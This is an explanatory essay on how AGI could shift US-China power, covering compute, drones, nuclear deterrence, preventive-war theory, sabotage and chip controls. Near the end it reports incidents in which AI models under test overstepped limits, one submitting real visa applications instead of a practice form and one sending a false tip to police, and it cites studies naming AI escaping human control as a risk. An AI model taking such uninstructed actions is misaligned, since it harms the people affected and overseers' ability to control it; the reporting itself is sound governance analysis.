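The two most likely leaders have opposite strengths. The computing figures come from Epoch AI, and the robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Resource | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| World AI supercomputing capacity, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 terawatt-hours | about 10,000 terawatt-hours |
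| Share of world manufacturing output, 2023 | about 17% | about 28% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |

The computing shares are the least certain, because Epoch AI could identify only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and companies may conceal some. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. If each matched an H100, and software were as efficient as the brain, the chips could do the thinking of five million people. Running day and night, they would match the hours of 21 million people on a 40-hour week, or about an eighth of the American labour force. Pruet and colleagues add that AI is not yet capable enough, or not yet used well enough, for computing on this scale to change the foundations of national power.

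China's main shortage is chips, not electricity. In 2024 it added about 600 terawatt-hours to its yearly electricity generation, enough to run 40 million H100s with data-centre overhead. If AGI arrived soon, the United States could run more of it at first, but China could use its AI in far more factories. Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 100,000 robots in 2024, and even with those added to its own, the United States would have less than half of China's total for the year. An American lead in AI would lead to greater physical output than China's only if industry in the United States or allied countries expanded before China obtained comparable AI and enough chips to run it.

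CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. It identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More influence over the world's information.
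3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale failures of AI to follow human intentions, or loss of control over it.
5. Political effects that follow from the other changes.

CNAS expects none of these mechanisms to make the first country with AGI dominant automatically. For growth to bring power, AI has to do valuable work at a lower cost than the alternatives, and the state has to turn the resulting wealth into influence. The fourth mechanism could weaken the leader most, because the leader would have put AI in charge of more of its economy.

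### Who might gain

Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight futures chosen for their potential impact and tested in 26 interviews. It does not present them as forecasts.

| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | American dominance |
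| Its rivals gain | Rough parity and a second cold war | Chinese dominance |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to states, firms and criminals | An "AGI coup" |
| Development stops | A treaty after a serious accident | War |

How many actors obtain AGI depends largely on its cost. If AGI takes enormous data centres, only large states and companies can build it, and controls on chips can keep rivals behind. If it becomes cheap, or the trained models are stolen, many groups obtain it and governments may lose power. In the coalition future, the United States and its allies restrict access to chips and adopt AGI faster than their rivals. Pavel and colleagues admit that leading in the technology might not bring this advantage, because a fast follower could get most of the benefits without paying for the discoveries.

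## What growth and automation would do to the military balance

Even a much poorer state can deter an attack if it has nuclear weapons. But Shulman thinks a state one or two years behind in an industrial explosion might be unable to defend itself. The leader might have far more equipment, or equipment so much better that its rival's numbers hardly matter. It might also acquire a single decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that shuts down enemy forces before they can respond.

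### More equipment

Armed forces can use only as many vehicles and aircraft as they have people to operate them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman points out that a state with 100 billion insect-sized drones could not give each one a human pilot. Drones that steer themselves avoid this limit, keep working where an enemy blocks radio signals, and can be much smaller than crewed machines. He thinks vast numbers of these drones could plausibly kill more people per dollar than nuclear weapons.

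Today's drones are far from this. In a 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said people remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine, so those drones depended completely on a communications link. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming breaks the link. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre says the drones at the front do not really work together. He expects small swarms in 15 to 20 years, and large-scale fighting too fast for people to manage in perhaps 30 or 40.

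Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, relying heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Making 100 billion at that rate would take 50,000 years. It would take about 15 years if production doubled every year, and six to ten years at Binder's doubling time of four to eight months. The amount of material is less of a problem, since 100 billion drones weighing one gram each would total 100,000 tonnes, about as much as one large aircraft carrier. But drones that small can carry only tiny batteries. Even the Black Hornet, a 33-gram reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, flies for only about 25 minutes, so larger vehicles would have to carry one-gram drones close to their targets.

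A RAND report examines how much numbers matter in battle. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, considers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 300 excellent fighter jets meet 950 cheaper robotic aircraft. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a robot. The report uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

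Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Robots: 1 × 950² = 902,500

A larger force both fires more shots and takes longer to destroy, so the robots win, with about 300 left when the last jet is shot down. According to ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the winning robot force would cost a third less than the jets.

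The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If aircraft met only in one-to-one duels, strength would be proportional to numbers, and the 300 jets could beat as many as 2,700 robots. Real battles fall between these two cases. ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time", but Burdette calls the report a preliminary assessment.

Where the square law does apply, an economic lead produces a larger lead in military strength. If a state has twice its rival's output and spends the same share on the same weapons, it has twice as many weapons and four times the strength. The rival would need weapons four times as good to compensate.

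Cheap drones can also help the weaker side. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that when a system costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one costing millions, the side losing the expensive systems may be unable to afford it. CNAS (2025) finds that cheap drones have already ended America's near-monopoly on precise long-range strikes. A follower with modest industry could therefore make an invasion very expensive, unless the leader had so many machines that it could accept almost any losses.

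### Better equipment

Shulman's example of superior quality is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He puts the casualty ratio at "hundreds or 1,000 to 1" and attributes much of it to guided weapons that reliably hit their targets. About 240 coalition troops died in combat, and many later estimates of Iraqi military deaths lie between 20,000 and 35,000. These figures give a lower ratio than Shulman's, roughly 80 to 150 Iraqi deaths for each coalition death.

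Technology was only part of the reason. Only about 8% of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped were guided. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that advanced weapons had such an extreme effect because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Many tank crews piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. US Marines in much older tanks also suffered very few losses. The coalition had more than five months to assemble its forces undisturbed, and then bombed Iraqi troops in open desert for over five weeks before the main ground attack.

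So the war shows what better technology can do against a badly prepared opponent, but not against a skilled one. Full cognitive substitution could make this distinction less important, because software could give every tank an expert crew. But a follower whose AI was a year or two old might also avoid the mistakes that Iraqi troops made, which would make the result less one-sided.

Shulman attributes the coalition's advantage to a technological gap of only a few decades. If AI sped up military research enough, a short lead could produce a gap that large. In a February 2026 paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, which would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing technology would be 50 years ahead of what planners now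 expect by the time that submarine retires. At the same pace, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary research.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that better predictions from incorrect theories could keep researchers using those theories for longer. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), the security scholar Herb Lin cautions that supporters of a new technology can describe its advantages and pass over its difficulties because nobody has it yet. Better weapon designs also have no effect until factories build the weapons and troops learn to use them.

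### Why armed forces adopt technology slowly

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says the cavalry was not enthusiastic about tanks. Officers have built their careers on existing ways of fighting, and they cannot be sure a new one works until there is a war. Like Ding, he thinks using a technology well matters more than having it first or even having the best version.

A recent example is the US Air Force, where a leadership culture centred on pilots slowed the adoption of remotely piloted drones, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. In 2024 the Air Force greatly increased funding for uncrewed fighters and planned to buy thousands, though pilots in crewed aircraft would command them. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, find that to benefit fully from drones, the Pentagon would also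 have to coordinate changes in training, organisation, leadership, facilities and several other areas.

Purchasing rules add to the delay. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that rivals may field autonomous systems and mass-produce munitions faster than the United States. It recommends judging weapons by the cost of each effect they achieve, which would favour cheap drones over a few excellent aircraft. Burdette suggests that American forces use AI to increase numbers and improve deception. He also favours mission command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to meet them. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND analysts expect mission command to survive because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and faster thinking alone does not change that.

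AI that could do all cognitive work would shorten some of these delays. It could write training manuals, rehearse battles in simulation and help redesign units. But legislators would still have to approve budgets, and commanders would have to trust weapons that had never been used in war.

### A single decisive capability

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if an AI company could suddenly supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, listed five problems:

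1. A "wonder weapon" could suddenly give one state a decisive first-mover advantage.
2. Widespread use of AGI could shift the balance of power among states.
3. AI could teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, such as malicious software.
4. An AI system could escape human control and become an independent actor.
5. The race for AGI could make the world less stable, because states might act on mistaken beliefs about their rivals' capabilities and intentions.

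His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit so many weaknesses that the victim could not strike back through cyberspace. The victim could still strike back with missiles unless the attack also disabled the systems that control them.

Public evidence as of late 2026 shows that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software with little human help. Pruet and colleagues cite cybersecurity as an example of "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. No public evidence shows that AI can disable a major power's armed forces. These forces keep many of their most important networks off the internet. An attacker could not rehearse on the real networks without risking discovery, and defenders could start repairs once the attack began.

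AI might eventually favour the defence in cyberwarfare. Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report suggests that AI could reverse this advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws. However, an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network might gain access to the whole network. The most dangerous period might be when AI is already good at finding flaws but governments still use old, unrepaired software.

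Better planning could also produce a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later. If one side's AI can plan eight steps ahead and the other's only five, the first can set traps that the second cannot foresee. Small improvements in AI might therefore have no effect until one lets a side plan far enough ahead to set such traps. Rivals might also get little warning, because they can't see discoveries made inside a data centre.

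ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* argues that debate too often centres on "superweapons" modelled on the nuclear era. Mitre agrees with Scharre that adoption is important, but a wonder weapon would be an exception. The most serious such weapon would be one that could prevent nuclear retaliation.

### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons, stop the order to launch them, or intercept the warheads in flight. Suppose 100 warheads survive the first attack and the attacker's defences have the same chance of stopping each one.

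| Chance of stopping each warhead | Expected number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even if its defences had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, the attacker should expect one to arrive, and one could destroy the centre of a large city. To have a 99% chance of escaping unharmed, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead. The table also assumes that the attacker knows these probabilities, although nobody could test the whole system before a war.

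**Silos** are the easiest weapons to find, because satellites can photograph them during construction, but destroying all of them in time is difficult. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target, about four missiles would survive. With three warheads per silo, there would still be a one-in-three chance that at least one survived. The defender can build more silos, leave some empty as decoys, or launch its missiles before the attack lands. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide. Shulman suggests that tiny drones could reach the weapons and sabotage them without giving any warning. Guards, sensors and defensive drones could make this harder, and the attacker would have to disable nearly every silo before anyone noticed.

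**Mobile launchers** are missiles on trucks, and an attacker would have to track each truck until the moment of impact. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres while a long-range missile is in flight. In the war that Shulman cites, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a single confirmed kill. Satellites and drones can watch much more closely today, and Scharre considers tracking such launchers a good use of AI. But the defender can use tunnels, decoys and false radio signals, and AI could coordinate these too. ScienceBlog argues that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. Its other argument, that combining data from many sensors is a type of problem that no amount of processing power is sure to solve quickly, is weaker because computers often find good enough answers to such problems.

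**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. One American Ohio-class submarine carries about 90 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could leave almost as many warheads as the 100 in the example. If eight submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, it would destroy all eight only 66% of the time. Pruet and colleagues note that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely heavily on their submarines staying hidden. Better superconductors could make magnetic sensors more practical, and AI is beginning to help search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

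A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to detect it from twice as far away. If underwater drones could detect a submarine within one kilometre, about 3.2 million of them could cover ten million square kilometres of ocean. No country could do that today, but an economy that made billions of machines could. Navies could respond with quieter hulls, decoys and attacks on the drones, or keep their submarines in defended waters close to home. An attacker would have to defeat all these measures and strike every submarine at about the same time.

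**Command systems** carry warnings to a country's leaders and orders to its weapons. An attacker might try to cut every link at once, or use AI to break the codes that protect messages. States therefore keep several separate channels, some on aircraft, and can authorise officers to act if the government is destroyed. British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions for that case. An attacker would have to be sure that all of these arrangements would fail. But making retaliation more certain also makes accidents more likely. In 1983, a new Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the new system.

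**Missile defence** would have to stop any remaining missiles. Shulman imagines thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each missile. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each had a 50% chance of success and failures were independent, 14 interceptors per warhead would give the 99.99% in the table. But failures are rarely independent. Lightweight decoys follow the same path as a warhead in space, because there is no air to slow them down, and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all the others. With a 5% chance of this, even 10,000 interceptors would have at most a 95% chance of stopping the warhead. The defence would also have to work against missiles that manoeuvre or fly low.

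### Whether deterrence could break down

Shulman thinks a large enough lead could overcome all these obstacles and let one state disable another's military without significant casualties on either side. Wiblin adds that governments might feel fewer moral qualms about such an attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI improved very quickly.

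Scharre considers a disarming strike "super unlikely" because an attacker would need to know the location of nearly every weapon in real time and have defences that could stop the one or two it missed. He also expects materials and aircraft engines to improve only gradually, whereas Shulman assumes explosive growth in both technology and production. Much of their disagreement is therefore about growth rather than nuclear strategy.

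Whether a leader could build enough interceptors before a rival responds depends heavily on speed. Using 10,000 interceptors against each of 100 missiles would take a million, or about 14.5 doublings from today's 44. At one doubling a year, a rival would have more than 14 years to respond. To reach a million within a two-year lead, the leader would have to double its stock about every seven weeks. This is not impossible, because a government can expand production of one weapon much faster than the whole economy grows, as the United States did with aircraft in the Second World War. But a rival could add decoys and warheads in the meantime, and the problem of shared failures would remain. At the growth rates Binder expects, mass production alone would probably not remove a large nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A breakthrough in finding submarines, combined with better defences, is a more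 serious threat, especially to Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

Pruet and colleagues conclude that the range of uncertainty about AI's effects is too wide to be useful for planning, and they do not predict which side is right. The former officials and experts they interviewed were not confident that anyone could predict these effects. The paper identifies three ways AI could change relations between states: through military force and deterrence, the resources that national power depends on, and each state's understanding of its rivals. Better understanding could make deterrence more stable by exposing preparations for a surprise attack, or less stable by revealing where weapons are hidden.

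A state may also react to a threat that its rival could never carry out. Scharre thinks China is rapidly building up its nuclear weapons partly because American drones, satellites and other technology make its leaders feel vulnerable. AI makes such fears harder to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

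## Why an expected shift in power can bring war or a bargain

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. This is puzzling because war harms both sides, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why states may still fail to agree on one. States hide or exaggerate their strength, so each can misjudge what the other would accept. They may also face a commitment problem, in which the side that is gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep to a deal later.

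### Why a promise of restraint fails

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid a weaker position later. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pursued its interests in the Balkans at the expense of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. On this account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

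Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the size and speed of the shift matter most. In his simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases by D all at once, and a war would destroy a share d of the disputed good. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state is sure to attack when:

D × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 15% of the good, a shift of about 18 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to bring war. If war destroys half of it, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

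### A small example

Suppose a state holds 50% of a disputed good and expects to hold only 10% after its rival has grown. If it fights now, at its present strength, it expects on average to keep 50%, minus losses from the war equal to 15% of the good's value, which leaves 35%. If the shift were immediate, waiting would leave it with 10%, so war would look better. The table, which covers 20 years and values each year equally, shows what happens if the shift comes later.

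| Years until the shift | Average share from waiting | Average share if the rival gives up the whole good until then | Guaranteed later share that makes waiting as good as war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 32.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 20% |
| 15 | 40% | 77.5% | None needed |

War looks better than waiting if the shift is less than 12.5 years away. The rival could still prevent war by giving up more of the good before the shift. If the shift is less than about five and a half years away, though, even the whole good would be too little, and only a guarantee about the later years would be enough.

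With the shift five years away, a guaranteed 30% afterwards would make waiting as good as war, and a larger share would make it better. The rival would also gain. If it also lost 15% by fighting, it would be left with 35%, whereas the 30% guarantee would give it an average of 65%. But after five years the rival could break the guarantee and take 90%, and the weaker state would have to accept this.

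A credible guarantee therefore has to change what the rising state can do later. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) shows in a model without hidden information that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. A country with a lead in AI could, for example, let its rival have a fixed share of the world's chips. Powell's work suggests that such bargains can prevent war only if a small concession does not cause a large jump in military strength. A country can hand over chips in small batches, but a trained model that can do any researcher's job is much harder to share gradually, because whoever receives it gets the whole ability at once.

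The example assumes that both sides foresee the shift and agree on its size, that war would prevent it, and that the war's result would last. With the shift five years away, preventing it is worth 30% of the good, the difference between 50% and the 20% from waiting. War with losses of 15% makes sense only if the chance that the shift is coming, multiplied by the chance that war would stop it, is more than 50%. A government that was 70% sure of each would put the combined chance at only 49% and should wait. Sabotage with losses of 2% would be worth trying if the combined chance were above 7%. War with losses of more than 30% would not be worthwhile even if the shift were certain.

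The theory also leaves some wars unexplained. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models keep the peace and let their strength grow. They consider Germany and Japan in the Second World War important exceptions. So a country that is pulling ahead in AI might also start a war, not only one that is falling behind.

### When nobody can see how close a rival is

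Governments cannot see progress inside a rival's data centres, so one might attack to stop a breakthrough that is not close, or fail to notice a real one. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, so a mistaken belief had been enough to lead to war.

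The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon himself is less worried in his paper, which RAND and Perry World House commissioned for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is poorer.

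A nuclear arsenal would guarantee a state in the example a share that does not depend on anyone's promise. Its share would not fall to 10% on matters vital to its survival, although it might on distant territory or terms of trade. This guarantee lasts only as long as the state believes its weapons would survive a first strike.

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do. She thinks that faster and more visible progress could be safer, and that AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her argument works for wars that start from misjudgement, but the commitment problem remains even if everyone has the same accurate information. Suppose an attack in the example has a 70% chance of success. A government that thinks the shift is 60% likely should wait, because the chance that the shift is coming and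 that an attack would succeed is only 42%. If better information makes the government certain that the shift is coming, that chance rises to 70% and the government should attack.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees speed itself as the problem. He expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop deterrence and set up ways to communicate, but Brundage thinks the strategic situation with AI could change within weeks or months. He also warns of "flash wars", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

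Karl Mueller of RAND examines whether the United States or China would attack, and argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. A government has a clear incentive to attack if it expects its rival to gain a monopoly on AGI. But China might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use, in which case an attack would destroy research it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A state that already had AGI might attack too, to stop others from getting it.

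### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage can prevent a dangerous race. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that expects this response has little to gain from trying.

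One important weakness of the analogy is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas this strategy requires a government to act on a guess about an unfinished project. Attacking too early starts a needless conflict, but a government that waits for proof may be too late to stop the project. The victim might also retaliate, especially if the attack killed people.

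Sabotage may also only delay a project. In the example, each year of delay is worth 2% of the good, so a campaign whose losses equal 2% of the good is worthwhile only if it delays the shift by more than a year. A delay that long is plausible if the campaign destroys a large data centre, but less so if engineers can restore a stolen or corrupted model from a backup. Mueller adds that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can be hard to trace, which makes it difficult to deter them by threatening retaliation. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

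### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as these improve. They advise against staking the country's security on winning the AI race or trying to slow it. A state that can survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. They model the strategy on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

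This approach requires no trust. In the example, if the declining state's defences let it keep 30% after the shift instead of 10%, waiting is as good for it as war. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge, which might make the strategy attractive to governments that still want to win.

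But resilience is expensive, and a state has to pay for most of it in advance. Mueller notes in an earlier paper that an attacker can choose any remaining weak point, such as a power line, a chip factory or a researcher. If an attack costs almost nothing, it may be worth trying even with a tiny chance of success. Resilience also fails if a rival's weapons improve faster than anyone can build defences against them, as they might if output doubled every few months.

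Rideout and threatened sabotage also work against each other, because sabotage only works if a rival's data centres are vulnerable, while a state that follows Rideout tries to make its own as safe as possible. If both powers hardened their projects, neither could count on stopping the other, and each would have to depend on surviving what the other built.

### Racing for a lasting lead

Supporters of a race hope that a large lead would let the leading country slow down when safety required it and negotiate from strength. This could work if the lead grew too quickly for rivals to respond. But rivals who saw it coming would have more reason to attack. In the example, bringing the shift forward from ten years to five lowers the value of waiting from 30% to 20%, and the rival can no longer secure peace with early concessions alone.

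The lead might not last either. Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state hackers. A race also encourages companies to take risks with safety. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had days or weeks to examine a new model that year, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

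### The case for an early deal

Shulman argues that rivals should prefer an early deal, because each fears helplessness more than it values dominance. Suppose a government rates helplessness at 0, dominance at 100 and a secure share of power at 80. An even chance of winning a race is worth 50, so the government should take the secure share. It would refuse only if it thought its chance of winning was above 80%.

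Both sides can believe they have such a good chance, though at most one can be right. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Fearon explains that Japan knew its own army better but could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. The leader in AI would have a similar problem. Demonstrating an unreleased model might reveal how it works or provoke sabotage, but claiming abilities without demonstrating them would not be convincing.

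Governments may also wait too long to make a deal. Before a breakthrough, the danger seems remote and the concessions seem large. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has less reason to accept an equal share. A country with a 90% chance of winning would reject the deal rated at 80, though it might still accept one that gave it a larger share. Brundage notes that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them the danger.

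A deal made in time still has to survive later changes in power. If it only promises each side a share of the wealth from AI, whichever side pulls ahead can break it. A deal that limits or divides chips is harder to break, but each government needs to know that the other is not hiding chips. Other states and companies would also have to join or stay too weak to matter.

Dangers that threaten both sides make agreement more attractive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not follow human intentions to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the example above, if the winner of a race had a one-in-four chance of losing control of its own AI and ending up helpless too, even certain victory would be worth only 75, less than the secure share.

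## Controls on chips, the pace of development and agreements between states

Shulman's sixth premise is that governments will have little time to respond. He thinks a system for tracking the world's AI chips would take years to prepare, while the decision to use it might have to come within months. Nuclear arms control has followed this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years negotiating START, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed on New START after about a year, largely because they could build on existing inspection methods.

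The table lists the main measures available. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who can use it | Time to prepare | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Governments and AI companies | Months | Companies report late or show only finished models |
| Limits on chip sales | The United States and a few supplier countries | Weeks for a rule, years for its full effect | Smuggling, rented computers, Chinese-made chips |
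| Locating and registering chips | Chip makers and governments | One to five years | Older or foreign chips stay off the register |
| Protecting trained models | AI companies, with help from intelligence agencies | Years | Insiders and stolen methods |
| Slower development | AI companies and governments | Days for a single company, much longer for all of them | Competitors continue |
| A verified agreement | Rival states | Years | Hidden data centres, or withdrawal |

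### Finding out how far AI has come

Governments can learn about AI progress fastest by asking the companies, because reporting needs no new hardware. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a new model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Thirty days might be enough to repair some weaknesses in a power company's software. But the period begins only when a company is ready to release a model, and by then it could have used the model for months to speed up its own research.

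Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It gets $10 million a year, enough to buy about 330 H100s at their 2023 price and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff now report informally to the White House, which could bring the centre more money or make its findings less independent.

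Reports of accidents provide a different kind of information. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Three federal agencies soon published voluntary guidance on such events. They define a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider manipulating the model. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses. If one near-miss in fifty turns into an incident, reporting them gives investigators fifty times as many cases to learn from.

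A company can report only what it has noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. On METR's chart, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, so it grows by about half a doubling in that time. Candour can also create legal risk, since a report that explains what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would help anyone suing the company. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI companies would have few drawbacks, but it would need exceptions for recklessness.

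### Limiting who can buy chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such controls can work because very few companies can design or make these chips. But Chinese buyers keep the chips they already have, so a new rule widens the gap in computing power between the two countries only gradually.

The best American AI chip that China can buy under licence is NVIDIA's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory, so on Carlsmith's central estimate each one can do about as much computation as a human brain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wants to develop its own chips, which he considers many years behind. Low orders help the controls in the short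 run, but China would no longer depend on American licences if it eventually made enough of its own chips.

Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested letting China buy NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips after two or three years, when better ones will be available. Such a delay would hold China back much less than a limit on the number of chips. If efficiency doubles every two years, a chip three years behind the best needs about 2.8 times as much electricity for the same work, and China has plenty of electricity.

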